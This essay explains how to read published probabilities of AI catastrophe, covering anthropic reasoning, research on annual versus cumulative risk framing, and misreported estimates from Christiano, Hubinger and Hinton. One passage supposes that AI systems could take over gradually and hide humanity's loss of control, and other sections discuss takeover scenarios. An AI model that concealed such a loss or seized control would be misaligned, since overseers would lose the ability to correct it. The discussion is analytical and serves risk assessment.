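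Philosophers have rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence, and one of them might have supported the anthropic shadow. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your world. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also give more weight to worlds with more observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), a forum post recommending Thomas's paper, started a discussion of this. The economist Philip Trammell tried a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10% and the world lasts at most two years. An observer in the second year who uses either assumption should assign a 36% chance to the higher risk, the same as with ordinary conditioning.

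Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that the two assumptions give different estimates if there is a second inhabited planet. Self-sampling then gives 38.5% and self-indication 35.7%, both still well below the original 50%. Trammell attributed the difference between the two to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle about whether humanity is likely to end soon. They agreed that a real shadow would probably need a theory that compares you only with observers at the same stage of history, and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for one.

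Toby Crisford's earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached much the same conclusion as Thomas, though Crisford warned that he was extremely uncertain. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) apply a related method to life on other planets in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They condition on all the evidence a person has, while allowing that that evidence could have been different, and find that it doesn't matter which group of observers you compare yourself with as long as the group is large enough. Alexey Turchin still defends the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon*. He argues that the main counterarguments fail, and that the Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and may be easier to upset than its long history suggests.

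The critics have the better case, but for AI the practical difference is modest. After one quiet year, Frida's annual risk is 4.74% if they are right and 5% if they are wrong. Her estimate for the original ten-year period falls from 32.6% to 29.0% or 30.6%, respectively. It falls in both cases because one of the ten years has passed. The gap in annual risk widens with time, and after ten quiet years her annual risk would be 2.6% if the critics are right and 5% if they are wrong.

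A bigger limit on the evidence from survival is that AI keeps changing. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, and Thomas defends using that record to rule out a high rate of extinction from natural causes. But the systems Clara expects in 2031 did not exist in any of those years, and having survived earlier systems tells even a critic of the anthropic shadow only a limited amount about them.

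### A takeover that leaves people alive

An AI catastrophe could also be a permanent AI takeover that people survive. The anthropic shadow wouldn't apply to such a takeover, even by Ćirković and colleagues' arithmetic. Their correction factor is exactly 1 when everyone survives, because people would find takeovers in their past as often as takeovers occurred. A year without a takeover is then ordinary evidence, like a year without a flood.

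The effect on survivors' estimates is smaller if people can survive some catastrophes. Suppose half of Clara's 1% for 2027 is extinction and the other half is a takeover that everyone survives and knows about. There is then a 99.5% chance that people are alive in January 2028 to hold an opinion, and in some of those futures they are certain of the catastrophe because it has already happened. Their estimates for the end of 2031 average 13.7%, which is closer to the original 14.2% than the 13.3% she would get if every catastrophe meant extinction.

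But people might not notice a takeover. If AI systems ran more and more of the economy and the government, there might be no particular day on which humans lost the ability to take back control, and the systems might have reasons to hide the loss. Clara can rule out a catastrophe in 2027 only if she would know by January 2028 that one had happened. If a takeover that year would have looked to her just like a quiet year, and extinction was never a possibility, then she has learned nothing by January 2028 and her estimate for the end of 2031 should still be 14.2%.

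## How people respond to annual and cumulative figures

In January 2027, Clara can tell people either that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% this year or that it is 14.2% by the end of 2031. She believes both, but the second figure will probably worry her listeners more. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s, mostly using the risks of car accidents and floods.

### Seat belts and flood insurance

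Few American drivers wore seat belts in the 1970s, although most knew that belts prevented injuries. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, suspected that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so buckling up for a single trip hardly seemed worth the effort. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving, which raised the chance of a fatal accident to about 1% and of at least one disabling injury to about 33%.

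Researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper. One group saw the risk of a single car trip, and the other saw the risk over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 4 of the 41 people (10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. A law requiring seat belts or air bags was supported by 54% of the single-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

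This effect can't be attributed to the time span alone, because Slovic and colleagues also told the single-trip group that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the lifetime group that they were "quite important". They asked people what they expected to do but did not check their later behavior.

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, studied how people judge flood risk. Participants imagined buying a house and rated the risk of living there from 1 to 10. Some read that the chance of a flood was 1% each year, and others read the equivalent figure for a longer period, such as 26% within 30 years. In both studies that compared the two, people who read the figure for the longer period gave higher ratings. The effect was modest. Yadav's *Interpretation of Risk Communication using Affect and Availability Heuristics*,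 a student project that repeated the work with earthquakes, lists average ratings between 5.3 and 6.3 for the four groups in the larger flood study, so the longer period can't have added more than about one point. In a third study, photographs of flooded houses also raised the ratings.

The best evidence comes from *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020), which reports six online experiments with more than 9,000 participants. In a typical version, participants owned an imaginary house and decided each "year" whether to pay 450 units of a made-up currency to insure against a flood that would cost 45,000. The experimenters paid one randomly chosen participant in every hundred real money according to their decisions. When participants read that the chance of a flood was 1% a year, 62% bought insurance in the first round, compared with 77% when they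 read that it was 26% over 30 years. The gap lasted through fifteen rounds, and in another experiment it was just as large when the insurance cost nearly three times the expected loss.

In the fifth experiment, Chaudhry and colleagues described the same 1% annual risk over five different spans.

| Span | Stated chance of at least one flood | Bought insurance in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 56% |
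| 5 years | 5% | 70% |
| 10 years | 10% | 72% |
| 30 years | 26% | 73% |
| 200 years | 87% | 72% |

Nearly all of the effect came from the step from one year to five. A likely reason is that many people ignore a 1% chance but take a 5% chance seriously. In an earlier farming game that Slovic and colleagues describe, 33% of players insured against a 0.2% chance of losing the farm, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of a much smaller loss, although the expected loss was the same.

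It's hard to say which group in the flood experiments chose better, because the premium of 450 equalled the expected loss, so buying and not buying were both reasonable. Chaudhry and colleagues also gave some people both figures. On average, these people bought insurance slightly more often than those who saw only the annual figure and slightly less often than those who saw only the 30-year figure. Chaudhry and colleagues take this as a sign that the cumulative figure informs some people and misleads others, though the differences were only two or three percentage points.

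The sixth experiment, which is more troubling for anyone who publishes risk estimates, kept the stated probability the same and changed the time span. A 26% chance of a flood within 10 years implies an annual risk of about 3%, while a 26% chance within 200 years implies about 0.15%, one-twentieth as much. Yet for probabilities below 50%, people bought insurance about equally often whether the span was 10 years or 200. Above 50%, the longer span made them less likely to buy. Many people therefore respond to the percentage and make little use of the time span.

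### Adding up a repeated risk

People could avoid these effects by converting annual risks into cumulative ones, but most do it badly. In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked people online to judge the chance of at least one flood over a long period. The answers fell into two clusters, one far too low and the other moderately too high. For a 1% annual risk over 30 years, an answer close to 1% would fall in the low cluster, and 30%, the sum of the annual risks, would fall in the high one. People who guessed too low also took more risks when choosing whether to insure.

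*Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports a quiz about the chance of meeting an infected person at events of different sizes, where the risk builds up over people instead of years. The average guess was only 2.5 percentage points too low, but many people guessed far too high and many far too low, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average.

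Even researchers make the mistake of adding risks together. In *Narrative visualizations*, Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025) studied how to explain accumulating risks, using a sample of 1,592 Americans on the day before Thanksgiving in 2020. Their materials stated that if 4% of people have COVID-19, a dinner for ten carries a 40% risk, which is 4% times ten. If the guests' infections are independent, the chance that at least one guest is infected is 33.5%, and it is lower if some of them live together and tend to catch it from each other.

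Fansher and colleagues note that a correct total can also seem too large to believe. A person who thinks of 4% as tiny may suspect a trick when told that it grows to a third over one dinner. In their follow-up study, people trusted the total more when step-by-step pictures showed how it arises, because they felt they understood it.

### The "100-year flood"

This has been a problem in American flood policy for decades. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses it to draw its flood maps. After one such flood, the chance of another the next year is still 1%, and the chance of at least one more during a new 30-year mortgage is 26%. The hydrologist Mace (2021) explains in *What's a 100-year flood* that many people whose house has just flooded believe they are safe for the next 99 years.

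Official documents now often use the term "1% annual chance flood", and FEMA also quotes the 26% figure. There is little evidence that this has helped. Bell (2004), in *Efficient and effective*, interviewed residents of Wimberley, Texas, about four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% annual chance, a 26% chance over 30 years and a map. The residents did not find the 26% figure helpful. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective*, probably using the same survey, also saw problems with the 26% wording. They found that people preferred concrete points of reference, and that the descriptions people understood were not necessarily the ones that persuaded them.

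This is hard to reconcile with the online experiments, where more people bought insurance after seeing the 26% figure. The difference may be partly because people who live with floods already have an opinion about them. When Chaudhry and colleagues repeated their experiment in flood-prone American counties, 72% of people bought insurance when shown the annual figure, and the 30-year figure raised that by only 6 percentage points. Telling people that their imaginary house was in a "Special Flood Hazard Area", FEMA's official label for high-risk zones, made no detectable difference. FEMA estimated that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had flood insurance, though price and other obstacles presumably matter at least as much as wording.

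### When the question gives no time span

Everyone in the insurance experiments at least knew which years their figure covered. Estimates of p(doom) often come without that information.

Katja Grace and colleagues directly tested how much leaving out the time span matters in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. A third group was given no time limit but was asked about these outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. No respondent saw more than one version of the question.

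| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no time span | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI, no time span | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and did not change the median. A lower mean makes sense, since any catastrophe within 100 years also counts as a catastrophe at some time. But individual answers varied so widely that two groups of these sizes would differ by that much by chance about one time in ten.

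Such a small difference has at least three possible explanations. The researchers may think nearly all of the danger falls within this century, so the limit excludes almost nothing. They may have assumed the question with no time limit was about the next few decades anyway. Or they may have paid as little attention to the time span as the people who treated 10 years and 200 years alike. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because all three predict similar answers when the limit is as long as a century. Comparing answers for "within 10 years" and "within 100 years" would be much more informative. Researchers who gave similar answers to both would have to either believe that almost all of the century's risk comes in its first decade or be ignoring the dates.

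The previous year's survey is weak evidence that researchers treated the risk question without a time span as asking about a step risk, which they expect to face whenever the technology arrives. Their mean answer was 15.7% in 2022, almost the same as in 2023, even though they brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 to 48 years between the two surveys, depending on the wording of the forecasting question. If they had been thinking of the next few decades both times, the earlier dates should have raised their risk estimates. But only 149 people answered the risk question in 2022, so a rise of about four points could have gone unnoticed.

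The answers to the third version of the question are a reason not to read too much into any of these numbers. A catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI is a special case of a catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median answer was twice as high, and the difference between the means is too large to be explained by chance. Naming a cause seems to have made the catastrophe easier to imagine, and it changed the answers more than the time limit did.

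Elsewhere in the same survey, answers depended heavily on whether the question specified the time span. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also covers the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until it would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Counting from 2023, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, in 2057, and the second group's put it 17 years away, in 2040. Someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 would therefore put the chance of such AI arriving by then below 50% if they used the first group's answers and above 50% if they used the second's.

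Surveys still use the question without a time span. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for the audience of an event at Harvard University. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' figure. The paper attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, changes to the question and its answer format, and more than two years of progress in AI. The two groups may also have had different periods in mind, but there is no way to tell from their answers.

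### Where the comparison with floods breaks down

A 1% annual chance of flooding and a 26% chance over 30 years describe the same risk if the annual chance stays constant. Clara's 14.2% by the end of 2031 adds information to her 1% for 2027, because it includes her forecasts for 2028 to 2031. If her listeners worry more when they hear 14.2%, they are partly reacting to what they have learned about her views, and they are right to do so.

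Some good advice about communicating flood risk does not suit AI risk. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that people who communicate very rare risks could use longer periods, for example by presenting a 0.1% annual chance as 18% over 200 years. Ana gives AI a 0.1% risk for 2026, but she would reach 18% over 200 years only if AI stayed as dangerous as it was in 2026, which she does not expect. Chaudhry and colleagues also warn that people may give less weight to stated probabilities when they believe a risk is changing, as flood risk is with the climate.

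One mistake that people made in the flood experiments would be more dangerous if the risk were rising. Some participants who had read that the chance of a flood was 5% over five years dropped their insurance after five years without one, apparently because they thought the danger had passed. Their risk in the sixth year was still 1%. The forecaster who agrees with Clara up to 2031 but expects the annual risk to keep growing by a percentage point a year puts the risk for 2032 at 6%, higher than in any earlier year. If her audience remembers only "14.2% by the end of 2031", they may relax in January 2032.

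Slovic and colleagues thought that experience would reduce drivers' concern about accidents, because every safe trip rewards driving without a seat belt. Quiet years could also reduce people's concern about AI. A driver learns almost nothing about the risk from one more safe trip, since the accident rate is already known from billions of others. Nobody knows the annual risk from AI, so a quiet year gives Frida some reason for reassurance. But if Clara is right that the risk is growing, people will have got used to AI during the years when it was safest.

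The experiments also mostly measure whether people will protect themselves, but someone worried about AI can do little alone beyond supporting laws or policies that might reduce the risk. The closest parallel is the question about making seat belts or air bags compulsory, where support was 24 percentage points higher among people who saw the lifetime odds. That result comes from only 79 people, and the experimenters were also trying to persuade them.

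## Reading published estimates of AI catastrophe

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe come from interviews, social media posts and surveys. Headline writers usually keep the percentage and often drop the details that give it a meaning. Before comparing two estimates, it helps to ask five things about each:

1. Which event is the estimate about?
2. What span of time does it cover?
3. What conditions does it assume?
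4. When did the person state it?
5. Is it one person's credence or a summary of many people's?

An estimate of AI catastrophe depends on which event it refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several moments that people conflate when they ask how much time is left. These include the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI systems, and human extinction. They could be years apart, and extinction need not follow at all. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but a 12% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by then. A journalist could quote either figure as the experts' p(doom).

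Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cites a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, then a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. The top of that range looks like the figure he gave Axios, but things could go "really, really badly" without causing human extinction.

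Shendruk's list runs from "more than 0%" for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to more than 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. None of the five entries gives a time span. Yudkowsky's estimate is probably conditional on someone building superhuman AI, since his book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who was sure nobody would ever build it could agree with the title and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

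### Christiano's one-year and three-year figures

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. That November he gave three public lectures in Toronto and a long interview, from which the press picked out two numbers.

Both numbers are estimates of AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition from the first lecture, in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition doesn't require deaths, so neither number is an estimate of extinction.

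Wells nevertheless claims in his subtitle that AI "will probably kill most of us". The closest claim in the passages he quotes is Christiano's remark that, for most people in the room, the most likely cause of death is an AI accident. But the most likely cause of death can have a probability well under half. Cancer is the leading cause in Canada and accounts for about a quarter of deaths there. If cancer killed a quarter of the people whom AI didn't, AI would be the more likely cause of death for anyone with more than a 20% chance of being killed by AI.

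Christiano gave the one-year figure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He said that the risk of takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that he would put it significantly above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him accurately, but the headline makes the estimate sound firmer than it was. Christiano said only which of two round numbers was closer, which would fit a credence of 7% as well as one of 15%.

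*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the three-year figure on the condition that AI labs "fail to take proactive steps". According to Wells, Christiano said in the lecture that takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. EconoTimes has the right probability and time span but a different condition. A company could take many proactive steps, such as hiring more safety researchers, and still develop AI as fast as it can. Christiano's estimate would then still apply under his wording but not under EconoTimes'. He also placed his hopes in governments sharply slowing AI development, and thought the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if they did.

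EconoTimes warned readers that the two figures cover different periods and that the longer one is conditional. The warning is useful because anyone who sees 10% for one year and 50% for three will be tempted to calculate the risk in the second and third years. On these figures, the world has a 90% chance of getting through the first year and a 50% chance of getting through all three. If it gets through the first year, its chance of getting through the next two is therefore 0.5 / 0.9, or 55.6%, which is equivalent to a risk of about 25% in each year. Christiano would then seem to expect the annual risk to jump from 10% to about 25%.

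He may expect that, but we can't infer it from these numbers. The 10% is his overall estimate, which allows for the chance that someone slows down, while the 50% assumes that nobody does. He described his first-year figure under that assumption only as significantly more than 10%, and the result of comparing it with the 50% depends heavily on what he meant.

| First-year risk at full speed | Risk in each of years two and three, if the three-year risk is 50% |
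|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 15% |

So at full speed the annual risk might rise, stay level or fall. Christiano added that "much of the risk is further out" than the next 12 months, but that would be true even if the risk stayed at 21% a year, because 29 of the 50 percentage points would still come after the first year.

The subtraction would work if he had also given an overall figure for three years. Suppose he thought full speed and a serious slowdown were equally likely, with three-year risks of 50% and 25%. His overall three-year risk would be 37.5%, which, with a 10% risk in the first year, would imply about 17% for each of the next two. The apparent jump to 25% comes partly from mixing two conditions.

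Retellings can also omit an estimate's time span. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with a 50% chance that things "end disastrously" if we press ahead as fast as we can. It states the condition correctly but leaves out the three-year span, and a disastrous end could include more than a takeover.

Christiano's statements are fairly consistent once their conditions are included. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. In September, as Axios reported, he had written that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (better methods of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). If "expect" means a probability above 50%, the two statements imply a chance of more than about 17% that developers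 build such a system within the year and lose control of it, assuming that they keep going at full speed and alignment doesn't improve. That is significantly more than 10%, although the loss of control might come some time after the system is built.

### Time passing or a changed mind

Christiano also told Patel that we had moved from a hypothetical risk at some point in the future to a severe one over the next 6 to 12 months. Someone who always expected dangerous AI in about 2027 could say this without having learned anything surprising, because the dangerous period is now less than a year away. So could someone who expected it in the 2040s and has since changed their mind.

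His reasons suggest that he is mostly the second kind, because they concern new evidence rather than the passage of time. He told the Toronto audience that the last three to six months had been extremely alarming to people who follow the field closely, and that they had seen roughly what they might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened. According to Constantin, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

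His earlier estimates suggest the same thing. On Patel's podcast in October 2023, he gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures most of its energy), and a 40% chance by 2040. Three years without such an AI could only have lowered the 15%. But in November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a single year at maybe one in three.

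The comparison isn't perfect, because a superintelligence might not be able to build a Dyson sphere straight away and because the one-in-three estimate assumes that nobody slows down. That assumption isn't enough to explain the change. Even if a slowdown ruled out superintelligence completely, he could stay at 15% only if he put the chance of no slowdown at 45% or less and saw no chance of superintelligence first arriving between 2028 and 2030.

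Christiano seems to have raised his estimate of whether an AI takeover will ever happen, as well as changing his view of when. Mowshowitz writes that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016, which would mean that only his view of the timing has changed. But in April 2023 Christiano posted a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with no deadline. If he now thinks full-speed development is more than 44% likely, the 50% chance of takeover he gives in that case is enough to put his overall estimate above 22%. This calculation doesn't count any takeover after a slowdown, when he still considers the risk exceptionally high, or any takeover after 2029.

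"AI systems take over at some point" is a fixed proposition, so in 2023 Christiano could not consistently have expected his credence in it to rise on average. But he says the speed of progress surprised him, and he could legitimately raise his credence for that reason.

A forecast from the same week is easier to interpret. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. After METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

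Lifland and colleagues specify the event, the date, the condition and the evidence that changed their forecast, so readers can see that the revision reflects evidence rather than the passing of time. The forecast isn't an estimate of catastrophe, but for someone who treats AI as a step risk, an earlier step means a higher risk in the next few years, even if the total risk doesn't change.

### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

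In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post that more than 100 million people saw, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes both statements.

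Coxon's date, "the end of the decade", means the end of 2030 at the latest, and Coxon gave no probability for it. Hubinger did give a probability, but for "the next decade", which runs to September 2036.

*10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) reports Hubinger's words correctly in its text, but its headline combines his number with Coxon's date and attributes the result to Coxon. Neither man had made that claim. Shendruk, who was criticising the estimate, also quoted Hubinger exactly, but a few lines later she described his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

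A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.05% a year. The same 10% over the 4.3 years from the post to the end of 2030 is equivalent to 2.4% a year, or 3.1% if "by 2030" means before 2030 begins. Someone who believed the misreport and assumed that the risk would continue at 2.4% a year would think Hubinger's estimate for the decade was 22%, more than twice the figure he gave.

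He probably doesn't think the risk is constant, though. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carries a BBC report in which Hubinger calls the risk from existing models "low" and says he worries that AI might soon develop and improve itself enough to threaten humanity. On that view, the risk is well below 1% in the first year and well above 1% in some later years. If he saw no risk at all before 2031, the remaining years would need about 1.8% each, and his true figure for "by 2030" would be zero. But if he expects superintelligence in 2028 and thinks it brings nearly all of the danger, most of his 10% falls before 2031, and the misreport happened to be nearly right. He doesn't say in his post which of these he believes.

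Axios compared Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety announcing, just before take-off, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Most passengers would take this as a comment on the plane they were sitting in, but Hubinger was worried about AI systems that nobody had built yet.

Other outlets made smaller changes. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept "within next decade" in the headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and Slashdot's version left the time span out of their headlines. Maxwell kept the span but changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and described the estimate as the risk "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post doesn't include that condition and gives the figure as his overall estimate.

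The missing "more than" matters when we compare Hubinger's estimate with other people's. EconoTimes also reported that the AI safety researcher Alex Turner put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. That is about 4% a year if it is constant, four times the rate implied by 10%. Hubinger's estimate covers the same event and period, so leaving out "more than" makes the two men seem to disagree, when they may hold the same view because one in three is more than 10%.

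Hinton's estimate is harder to compare because reports have attached his 10 to 20% to different events and time spans. In December 2024, *The Guardian* reported it as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. In 2025 he told CBS that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI taking over, without giving a deadline, and called this a wild guess. Axios repeated the extinction figure in September 2026 with neither a span nor a date. Over thirty years, 10 to 20% is equivalent to 0.4% to 0.7% a year, which is lower than Hubinger's minimum. Over ten years, it is equivalent to 1.0% to 2.2% a year, which is about the same as that minimum or higher. A reader of Axios therefore can't tell whether Hinton or Hubinger is more worried about the next few years.

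Hinton's figure may also be out of date. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton conceded at the Toronto lectures that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed. Field quotes no new probability from him.

| Person and date | Event | Span | Equivalent constant annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | 21% |
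| Turner | AI kills humanity | 10 years | 4% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | At least 1% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 0.4% to 0.7% |

The last column shows how much the span matters, but it isn't anyone's forecast for the coming year. None of these people said the risk was constant, and Hubinger has more or less said it isn't. Christiano's estimate also differs from the others partly because they are for different events, since he thinks people might survive a takeover.

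### Surveys that asked about several dates

A survey can avoid the problem with Christiano's figures by asking the same people about the same event on several dates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 for human extinction caused by AI, defined as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

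The arithmetic used for Christiano's figures also converts their median answers into annual risks. For example, the AI experts' 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050 imply about 0.054% a year over those twenty years.

| Period | AI experts, cumulative risk by the end | AI experts, annual risk | Superforecasters, cumulative risk by the end | Superforecasters, annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0025% | 0.0001% | 0.00001% |
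| 2031 to 2050 | 1.1% | 0.054% | 0.03% | 0.0015% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 3% | 0.039% | 0.38% | 0.007% |

Both groups expected the annual risk to rise steeply after 2030, about twentyfold for the experts and more than a hundredfold for the superforecasters. After 2050 the experts expected it to fall a little, while the superforecasters expected it to keep growing. The superforecasters also gave a very low total, so a low total is compatible with a forecast of fast-rising risk. The table also shows that a single long-range figure can mislead. Spreading the experts' 3% evenly over the whole period gives 0.039% a year, about 16 times their annual estimate for the 2020s.

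These are medians, so the difference between two of them may not equal the median of the forecasters' own increases. Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 5% and 0% for 2050, and 10%, 6% and 2% for 2100. The medians are 1% and 6%, a difference of five percentage points, but the forecasters' own increases are nine, one and two points, with a median of two. The annual risks in the table come from the group's median for each date and may not match any participant's views.

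A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. Shendruk reports that individual answers for 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every group. The highest group median was only 4.75%, among people who study extinction risks in general.

The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues supports less of this arithmetic because its only stated deadline for the catastrophe was 100 years away. Its median of 5% is equivalent to 0.05% a year, and its mean of 14.4% to 0.16% a year. The two figures come from the same answers but differ by a factor of about three, so a writer can make AI researchers sound calm or alarmed by choosing which one to report.

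Both surveys are now mostly of historical interest. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the following 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

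This doesn't prove the extinction estimates were too low, because someone can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. But if the experts tied their estimates to the technology rather than to the calendar, some of the risk they assigned to 2031–2050 should move into the 2020s. Even at the 2031–2050 rate, their median would be about a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum.

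Newer surveys don't fill the gap well. According to Shendruk, nothing since 2022 has matched the tournament's scale. The survey of the Harvard audience is more recent, but its question didn't specify a time span.

### The case against publishing numbers

Some critics think that nobody should publish these probabilities. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a percentage implies expertise and evidence that its author doesn't have. When people hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. By contrast, epidemiologists during the COVID-19 pandemic could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure, agrees that AI poses serious risks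 and wants people to explain publicly how things could go wrong, but without made-up numbers.

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that combining hunches doesn't improve them. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's. Grace and colleagues warn in their paper that experts in a subject often forecast it badly. Shendruk also thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as a scam in which criminals used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

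The response to Hubinger's post supports the critics' case better than their own arguments did. In one short sentence he gave the event, the span and the caveat that this was his personal view, and the post was dated. Within about a week, two writers had moved his deadline forward by almost six years, and one of them was a critic who had just quoted him correctly. Experiments on flood insurance suggest that many readers would have paid little attention to the span anyway. And if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to hold forecasters accountable for estimates that were far too low. One could reasonably conclude that publishing such a number mostly spreads estimates that nobody holds, and that the forecaster's job title lends them authority.

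But the same week also showed that when a warning has no number, other people may supply one. Coxon wrote only that AI "could" kill us all by the end of the decade, avoiding a number as Gold later advised, but Chen's readers saw a headline that put his estimate at 10%. When Christiano told the Toronto audience that the risk of a takeover was high, Wells first asked what "high" meant. Some listeners would have guessed 5% and others 90%, and they learned from Christiano's answer, "something like a coin flip", that both guesses were wrong about his view.

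Numbers also help people find out how much they disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil, for what he thought would be a debate. They disagreed mainly about whether AI will improve itself quickly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that the world needs a plan in either case. If one had said "unlikely" and the other "likely", their disagreement would have seemed larger. Gold accepts that probabilities can be useful for comparing and updating beliefs, but other people can only compare beliefs that someone has stated.

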